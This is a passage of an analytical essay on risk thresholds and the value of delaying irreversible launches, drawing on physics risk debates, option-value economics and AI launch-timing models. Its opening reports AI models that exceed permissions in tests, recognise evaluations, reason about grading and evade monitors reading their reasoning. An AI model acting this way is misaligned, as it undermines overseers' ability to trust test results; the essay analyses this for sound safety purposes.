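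A perfect score from 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent when it ran without the safeguards used in its public version.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how much the zero result shows. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a collection called ExploitGym, where a model succeeds by finding a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software as bait. The post argues that the setup was contrived and easy to recognise as a test. In at least half of the runs, the model's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade it. OpenAI published its report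 on the model's safety, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and six days later added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two newer models. According to the main findings, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, expects such tests to become more misleading over time and so reads the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

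To see how much evaluation awareness can matter, suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test are evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it recognises the test in half of 300 clean runs, 150 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. If it recognises the test in 99 percent of them, only three count, and the bound is 63 percent. Testers don't know how often the model recognises the test, because it can do so without writing that it has. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already did this.

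Repeating a test adds little evidence, because a model that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it again. Ten thousand clean runs of the flag test would give a very precise estimate of the model's behaviour in that test, but little evidence about its behaviour in real work. Tests that the model finds harder to distinguish from real work would add more. OpenAI, for example, has used simulations based on its staff's traffic with Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would misbehave.

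None of this shows that a model which recognises tests behaves badly outside them. A well-behaved model could also recognise tests. Its clean record would then be accurate, but people could not use that record to tell it apart from a model that behaves well only when tested.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A theoretical argument can sometimes settle whether a system is safe when testing cannot. For software, the strongest such argument is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

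Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including this kind of doubt. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but readers think the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so calculating the one in a billion more precisely would make no practical difference.

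The chance that an argument is flawed can also matter when the estimated risk is larger. In the standard example, suppose an argument implies a risk of 1 percent, which gives launching an expected value of 8.9. If the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 50 percent, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 percent. The expected value of launching falls to −1.9, so people should not go ahead.

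Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in a theoretical argument into three kinds. The calculation may contain a mistake. Engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave out something important. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7. The background theory may also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

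Ord and colleagues also look for evidence of how common flaws are. One statistical estimate implies that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Not every serious flaw leads to a retraction, so they consider a flaw rate of one in a thousand optimistic for a typical argument, though physics may do better than medicine. The other number, P(*X* | not *A*), is harder to estimate, and they admit that people have very little idea what it should be.

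Doubt about an argument could in principle lower the estimated risk, but it will usually raise a figure as close to zero as the report's, because almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper and conclude that even if it has only a 10 percent chance of being right, a reader should raise the figure from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

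Doubt about a safety argument shrinks when a second argument supports the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same theory give less protection because they can share flaws, as separately written programs can.

### Igniting the atmosphere

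Before the first atomic bomb tests in the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. They could not test this safely, so they calculated. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the analysis by Konopinski and colleagues as a fairly definitive refutation. They concluded that there was no reason to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain the reaction, but noted a "distant probability" that it could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

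They gave no probability of disaster, but a figure of three in a million became famous. In an interview published in 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been prepared to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was above that figure, and that calculation had supposedly put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the analysis that would yield such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had played a central part in the original work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

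Bethe was confident because, according to the physics, the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise. His claim was about P(*X* | *A*) in the formula. The "distant probability" belongs to the other half, and nobody had estimated it. The bomb did not ignite the atmosphere, but the Castle Bravo error nine years later shows that bomb designers could still leave an important reaction out of a model when they knew that the stakes were high.

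### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York was about to start, some people worried that it would create a black hole. While trying to reassure them, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned that the collider might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. If strangelets existed, were stable and carried a negative charge, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into its own kind of matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this possibility "not plausible", but mentioning it seems to have started a new scare, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

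The laboratory asked Wilczek, Robert Jaffe and two other physicists for a review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the disasters and that safety was no reason for delay. The theoretical argument was that each condition necessary for a disaster was very unlikely. But theory can change. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders of the time could not make black holes.

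The physicists also argued that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could create an object capable of destroying a planet, astronomers should see the damage. The rule of three applies to this long record of harmless collisions. By the review's estimate, RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions of gold nuclei over ten years. To bound the chance of disaster over that period at one in a billion, physicists would need about 600 billion billion comparable natural collisions without harm.

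Cosmic-ray collisions may differ from those in a collider, just as the conditions of any test may differ from those of real use. Any strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at high speed and might break up or pass through the Moon. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could produce one that is almost at rest. Dar and colleagues (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of running RHIC.

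Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it calculates. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a real gap. Observers can exist only where no such disaster has happened, so we would find that the Earth had survived whether disasters were rare or common. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier bound.

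### Kent's objection

Kent accepted the bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were small enough. The main bound from Dar and colleagues was two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With a world population of about 6 billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. The review's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Few people would call an experiment safe if the only assurance were that it would kill no more than 120 people on average. Kent compared the collider with official policy on radiation and argued that the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

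The physicists had also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But over that time, their upper bound on the risk, two in a billion per year, adds up to certainty, so it does not rule out the destruction of the Earth. The first version of the laboratory's review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the reviewers withdrew them and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

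Kent emphasises that the figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not a forecast. The risk could be that large without contradicting astronomical observations, but it could also be zero. Kent also set aside the theoretical case against strangelets, which the review treats as sufficient on its own. His objection therefore refutes the claim that the cosmic-ray bounds were reassuring by themselves, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

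The two lines of argument are stronger together. Suppose the theoretical case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the bound from Dar and colleagues holds even then. The ceiling falls from 120 expected deaths to 0.12. But if their argument has a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when both arguments fail, the possibility of error adds 18 expected deaths. Most of the remaining risk again comes from possible errors in the arguments. These inputs are rough guesses, and whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a separate dispute.

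When the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was about to start near Geneva, Giddings and Mangano argued in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) that several physical theories predict a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would show them to be harmless. If a black hole were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or black holes of the same kind would destroy dense stars much faster than astronomers observe. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applies a similar analysis to a proposed collider with several times the LHC's energy.

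Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the risk at less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate must be far greater than that. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it should settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster if the argument were flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they wanted to see an argument for a figure that low.

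A defender of the LHC could answer that a mistake in a safety argument seldom means that the danger is real, as the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found illustrates. Neither side can measure how often such a mistake hides a real danger, but people can make undetected mistakes less likely. Both Ord and colleagues and Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommend having one team make the case for safety and another attack it.

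## The value of being able to launch later

People who cannot establish today whether a launch is safe may still expect to know more in a year. In 1974, two papers showed that an irreversible project can be worth postponing if better information is on the way, even when its expected value is positive. Economists had previously recommended going ahead with any project whose expected benefits exceeded its expected costs.

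### The irreversibility effect

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Fisher gave a simple form of the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner must decide whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is final, but a planner who preserves the land faces the same choice again in the next period, when the benefits of each option are known.

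Analysts often replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages, which amounts to making the second decision today, without the information that will be available later. Fisher admits to having done this too. This mistake can undervalue preservation but never overvalue it, by the inequality behind Good's theorem on free evidence.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Under this irreversibility effect, someone who expects better information later should keep more options open now. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested the prediction in a laboratory, using choices presented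 as portfolio and investment decisions, and found strong support for it.

### Three ways to value not launching

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model in which people can launch in the first period or, if they don't, in the second, when they know the facts. Launching now leaves no later choice, so its value is the same however carefully people think about the future. But the value they put on not launching now depends on what they believe they can do afterwards.

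Take the standard example at a 5 percent risk. Suppose that people will learn after one period whether the launch is safe, and that waiting reduces the value of a launch by 10 percent. If they think the choice is now or never, not launching is worth 0. If they know they can launch later but expect to learn nothing, it is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. If they also expect to learn the truth, they will launch only if the system is safe, so it is worth

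0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) = 8.55

| What people assume | Launch now | Don't launch now |
|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 4.5 | 0 |
| Can launch later, will learn nothing | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Can launch later, will learn the truth | 4.5 | 8.55 |

Holding is therefore worth almost twice as much as launching now, even though launching now passes the usual test of having a positive expected value.

Traeger names the differences between these values. Net present value (NPV) is the value of launching now minus the value of never launching, here 4.5. Simple option value (SOV) is what people gain from being able to launch later even if they learn nothing, here 4.05 − 0 = 4.05. Quasi-option value (QOV) is what they gain from learning during a delay, given that they have not launched, here 8.55 − 4.05 = 4.5. They should launch now only if

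NPV > QOV + SOV

In the example, the net present value of 4.5 is less than 8.55, so they should hold. Comparing the net present value with the quasi-option value alone would give a tie at 4.5, because it would leave out the 4.05 units that people could still collect by launching a period late.

The quasi-option value is 90 percent of the 5 units that an infallible test was worth at this risk, because the information arrives one period later.

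### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a different measure in their 1994 book on investment. They compared a chance to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Their option value is the value of the best choice when people can wait and learn, minus the value of the best choice when they must decide now or never. In the example, it is 8.55 − 4.5 = 4.05, which equals the simple option value only by coincidence.

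Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ, and Traeger works out the general relation between them. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds to the value of a delay, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what people gain overall from being able to delay. In the example, learning adds 4.5, but waiting reduces the launch's value by 0.45, so the overall gain is 4.05.

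The two measures agree when nobody would launch without more information. At a 20 percent risk, launching now is worth −12 and the simple option value is zero. Holding is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so both measures equal 7.2. People using an ordinary calculation would abandon this launch and lose an opportunity worth 7.2 units.

Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the more direct guide to the decision. If it is positive, people should wait. If it is zero, they should launch when the net present value is positive and drop the project when it is negative. Quasi-option value and simple option value are more useful for explaining why waiting is worthwhile.

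Launching at once is sometimes better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. It is worth 1 if people start now. If they wait and learn the outcome first, it is worth 1.5 before the loss from delay. Waiting is therefore better only if delay destroys less than a third of the project's value. In the standard example at a 5 percent risk, delay would have to destroy about 53 percent of the value before people should launch at once.

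### A lower risk threshold

Being able to wait lowers the risk at which people should launch immediately. Write *d* for the share of the gain that a delay destroys. Launching now is better than waiting to learn the truth if

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *G*

which simplifies to (1 − *p*) × *d* × *G* > *p* × *L*. The threshold for launching now is therefore

*p* = *dG* ÷ (*dG* + *L*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1 percent

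This is the original formula, with the gain replaced by the part of it that would be lost by waiting. People who delay a safe launch still get 9 of its 10 units, so launching now gains them only 1 extra unit and risks losing 100. The ordinary threshold of 9.1 percent still applies when the choice is now or never. If the chance that the launch is unsafe is between 1 and 9.1 percent, launching now is better than abandoning the launch but worse than waiting.

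Waiting helps only if people learn something during the delay or safety work lowers the risk. Otherwise, it reduces the value from 4.5 units to 4.05. Suppose people have a probability *q* of learning the whole truth during the delay and otherwise learn nothing. Waiting is then worth 4.05 + 4.5*q*, which exceeds 4.5 when *q* is above 10 percent, so a fairly small chance of a conclusive answer can justify waiting.

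A hold can also be justified if it gives only an imperfect answer. If it provides a single result from the earlier imperfect test, holding at a 5 percent risk is worth about 6.8, and the risk threshold for launching now is about 2.3 percent. But another year of the same testing may reveal almost nothing about a very rare failure or a model that recognises tests, so anyone arguing for a hold has to say what they expect to learn from it.

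### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reached a similar conclusion while studying why business investment rises and falls so sharply. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, gives this rule: invest now only if

cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

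In the standard example, delay loses 1 unit in the 95 percent of cases in which the launch is safe, or 0.95 on average. A mistaken launch loses 100 units in the other 5 percent, or 5 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 4.05 units, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value.

The rule doesn't depend on good news, because people who waited would launch anyway if the news were good. Waiting is valuable only because bad news would stop them from launching. Economists call this the bad news principle.

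Surprisingly, the principle implies that a larger gain from a safe launch does not by itself strengthen the case for launching now. Suppose that delay always costs 1 unit, and that the gain from a safe launch rises from 10 to 1,000. At a 5 percent risk, launching now is worth 945 and waiting is worth 949.05. Waiting is better by 4.05, the same as when the gain was 10. Bernanke points out that an investor may have good reason to start a project with a small positive value at once while deferring another whose value is enormous.

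A change can make a project more attractive on average and also strengthen the case for waiting. If the gain rises from 10 to 30 and the loss from 100 to 200, the expected value of launching now rises from 4.5 to 18.5. The advantage of waiting also rises, from 4.05 to 9.05, because waiting could avoid a larger loss. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* similarly finds that changes affecting only sufficiently high profits can have no effect on the point at which a firm should invest.

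These comparisons assume a fixed loss from delay, which is often unrealistic for a launch. The more lives a treatment would save, the more may be lost by delaying it. If waiting loses 10 percent of the gain instead of 1 unit, the launch that gains 1,000 is worth only 855 after a delay, and people should go ahead now. A large benefit is therefore a reason to hurry only if waiting would lose a substantial part of it.

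Bernanke also explains why two launches with the same estimated risk may call for different decisions. He pictures beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, where each observation adds a marble. If 1 marble in 20 is black, the estimated risk is 5 percent, and one more black marble raises it to 9.5 percent, just above the ordinary threshold. If 100 marbles in 2,000 are black, one more barely changes the estimate. People with little evidence can therefore expect to learn more by waiting for the next observation.

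The value of waiting depends on whether uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. Bernanke gives the example of an energy-importing economy whose suppliers have formed a cartel. Firms don't know whether the cartel will last, so they may postpone buying both energy-saving and energy-using equipment until they find out. If they expected never to find out, they would have no such reason to wait.

### Launches that are a matter of degree

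For an all-or-nothing launch, the prospect of better information later never weakens the case for waiting, whatever people's attitude to risk. It makes waiting at least as valuable as it was before and doesn't change the value of launching now. But some irreversible actions, such as emitting carbon dioxide, can be done in different amounts. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need to be modified for such actions.

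Larry Epstein published the main mathematical result in 1980. Let *x* be the amount people do now, and let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the best value they can expect in the future if they then hold beliefs *π*. The result depends on the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, which measures how doing a little more now changes this value. If the slope is concave in *π*, so that averaging over more widely spread beliefs lowers it, better information should lead people to do less now, and if it is convex, to do more.

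Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply this result to a product that may turn out to be toxic. People enjoy using it in two periods, but the harm grows with their total use, and scientists may learn between the periods how harmful it is. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning more should lead people to use less in the first period only if they are prudent enough.

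Prudence has a technical meaning here. It measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier, while risk aversion measures how much they dislike risk. If *v* is the utility of future consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. The condition for using less now is

*P* ≥ 2*A*

Better information has two opposite effects on how much people use now. They can expect to manage the danger better, so they have less to worry about and can use more. But their future exposure also becomes more variable, because they will use a lot after good news and little after bad, and prudent people prepare for that by using less now. The condition determines which effect is larger.

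Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is constant at a value *γ*. When *γ* is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much. Prudence is then (*γ* + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is *γ*/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so the condition holds only if *γ* is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100. Explaining the high returns on shares would require a *γ* of about 30. If *γ* is above 1, the prospect of learning would lead people to use more of a possibly toxic product today.

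Irreversibility can counteract this. In a numerical example with *γ* at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that increasing how much people would learn lowered the best level of current use from 10 to 4. It fell below 2 when people also could not remove any of the toxic stock later. With *γ* at 1, learning reduced current use only when it was informative enough for this limit to matter. With *γ* at 2, the effects of learning and irreversibility conflicted, so learning more sometimes reduced current use and sometimes raised it.

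Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the prudence condition is sufficient but not necessary. They disagree with Gollier and colleagues less than this suggests, because Gollier and colleagues ask when every improvement in information leads to more caution, while Narain and colleagues point out that a particular improvement can do so even when the condition fails. In their simulations, the irreversibility effect failed because people were unwilling to shift consumption between periods, not because they were risk averse. They consider such cases special, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up discounted benefits over time.

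Narain and colleagues also question which choice is the flexible one. A firm may have to buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but be able to hire workers afterwards. If workers cannot easily replace machines, having more machines lets the firm produce a wider range of output. A firm that expects to learn about prices should then buy more machinery now, even though it cannot undo the purchase.

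### When waiting is irreversible too

Climate policy involves a similar dispute about which choice keeps more options open, since both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls a policy's unrecoverable costs sunk costs and calls the permanent damage it prevents a sunk benefit. Sunk costs favor delaying the policy, while sunk benefits favor adopting it now.

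In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions, and the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, the government should act when that harm reaches a certain level. Because the government can wait, it should act only when the harm reaches that level times *b* ÷ (*b* − 1), where *b* is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises. With a discount rate of 4 percent and harm that has no trend and varies by about 20 percent a year, *b* is 2, so the harm must reach twice the standard level. If the harm varies by 10 percent a year, it must reach about 1.4 times that level.

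Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighed the two kinds of irreversibility against each other. In the model, governments first choose between early and delayed emissions cuts. In 2020 they learn how harmful warming is and choose whether to stabilise carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10 percent chance that the damage is 7.8 times as large as it would otherwise be. The option value of early cuts is the value of learning how harmful warming is if cuts were made early, minus the value of learning it if they were delayed.

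In the central case, information was worth 2.89 percent of a year's gross world product after early cuts and 2.64 percent after delayed ones. Early cuts therefore had an option value of 0.25 percent, which reduced their apparent disadvantage from 0.51 to 0.26 percent. Across ten sets of assumptions, the option value favored early cuts in six and delayed cuts in four. It favored early cuts more strongly when the energy system was slow to change, because switching later would be expensive. The option value was not large enough in any of the ten cases to reverse the conclusion of an ordinary analysis.

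Earlier climate models also gave conflicting results. According to Ha-Duong, Nordhaus found that uncertainty raised the best rate of emission cuts by about half, while Kolstad, using a version of the same model, found that sunk investment usually mattered more than irreversible warming. Theory explains why each kind of irreversibility matters, but finding out which matters more requires numerical estimates.

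Holding a launch may also cause permanent harm, such as deaths from malaria while a gene drive is delayed. In the standard example with a 5 percent risk, holding is better by 4.05 units. Launching now would be better if waiting carried more than a 4.05 percent chance of another 100-unit loss that launching would prevent.

Holding may also end the ability to launch. If the chance of this is 50 percent, the value of holding falls from 8.55 to about 4.3, and launching now becomes slightly better. If it is certain, holding is the same as abandoning the launch, and the ordinary threshold applies again.

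Waiting also loses its advantage when only the launch can provide the information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the example of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the irreversibility effect can disappear in this situation.

### Waiting to regulate AI

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, uses option value to argue against passing AI laws too early. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. Rinehart argues that rushed laws are likely to be bad because nobody yet knows which problems AI will cause. AI would still be regulated in the meantime, because the United States already had consumer protection law, powers to recall products and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

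In this argument, the new law is the commitment that is hard to reverse, and waiting is the flexible choice. A legislature can repeal a law, but it cannot give companies back what they spent on complying or recover research they dropped. Someone worried about publishing dangerous model weights could apply the same theory to the release instead. On that view, a law requiring testing first would preserve the option to publish, because a developer that has to wait can still publish later.

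Which argument is stronger depends on what can happen while legislators wait. Suppose a law would cause an unrecoverable loss of 3 units and prevent a loss of 100, which has a 5 percent chance of occurring without it. Legislators will learn in a year whether the danger is real. If they pass the law now, the loss is 3. If they wait and no developer releases the system during the year, they will pass the law only if the danger is real, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If a developer does release it, the law comes too late and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a release during the year is below about 59 percent.

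Rinehart answers critics who fear catastrophe by pointing to existing legal tools, and adds that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Detection can replace a new law only if officials can find the danger and stop it before the harm becomes permanent. Existing powers might let officials do that while a model is only on its developer's servers, but not once its weights are public.

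## How long to wait while safety improves

In the examples so far, delay helped because people learned more about the launch, while its danger stayed the same. Engineers can also use the time to make the launch safer each year, but other harms continue in the meantime, and at some point another year of delay does more harm than good.

### Binder's condition for the best date

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a simple model, published by Binder in 2021, of when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that something else, such as nuclear war, destroys humanity. The launch carries a one-off risk *p*, which falls as safety work continues. If the launch succeeds, the background danger ends.

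For a good outcome, humanity must survive until the launch and the launch must then succeed. The best date to launch is when the chance of success, 1 − *p*, is growing each year by the same percentage as the background hazard reduces the chance of survival. Waiting raises the chance of a good outcome before that date and lowers it afterwards.

Suppose that the safety progress rate is constant, so the risk falls by the same proportion *g* every year. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which is about 0.105 when *g* is 10 percent. The chance of success then grows at a rate of *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Setting this equal to *h* gives the risk at which people should launch:

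*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, this takes 29 years, and waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 96 percent.

Someone who faces a larger hazard should launch sooner. A government that saw a 1 percent annual chance of its own destruction would wait only about 8 years and launch at a risk of 8.7 percent, far above the best level for humanity. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, abandoning the launch is never best, because another disaster would eventually destroy humanity and even a slim chance of a successful launch is better than none.

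### Launching now or never

In his own models, Bostrom counts ordinary death as the background harm instead. He considers only people alive today and looks for the launch date that would give them the most years of life. About 170,000 of them die each day, and this is the main danger of waiting, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The simplest calculation allows no waiting. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

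(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 percent

This is the ordinary risk threshold, *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 percent. If the launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years and did not improve quality of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

### The best delay

Bostrom then lets people choose the date. Let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk of the launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at the rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, expected life-years are

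E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The sum is largest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or at once if the formula gives zero or less.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year and an initial risk of 20 percent, the expression in square brackets is 1.074. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. The best delay rises to about 9.4 years at an initial risk of 50 percent and 13.8 years at 80 percent.

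In all three cases people launch at the same risk. When the risk is *p*, another year of safety work lowers it by about *r* × *p*. But during that year a person has a chance *m*₀ of dying and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The year is also a year of life in itself, which is worth a fraction *m*₁ of the 1,400 years. The gain and the loss balance when *r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁, so the risk at launch is

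*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19 percent

The initial risk determines only how long it takes to get there. If the risk is already below 19 percent, people should launch immediately.

This is almost Binder's formula, but with an individual's 2.5 percent annual chance of death in place of humanity's 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction. That change accounts for nearly all of the difference between launching at a risk of 0.9 percent and launching at 19 percent. In the earlier example, where the best delay for humanity was 29 years, about half of the people alive today would die of other causes before the launch.

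The length of the best delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. These are the results for an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Safety progress per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months |

When safety improves very slowly, a year of work removes less risk than ordinary mortality adds, so waiting is not worthwhile. When it improves very fast, people wait for a much lower risk but reach it quickly. The longest delay, about 9.6 years, occurs at an intermediate rate of 7 or 8 percent a year. A planner therefore needs a good estimate of how fast safety will improve, but nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

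### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. A discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the value of life after a successful launch from 35 times that of life without one to about 1.8 times, and lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent. The claim that people should accept extreme risks for a very long life therefore depends on their caring about its distant years.

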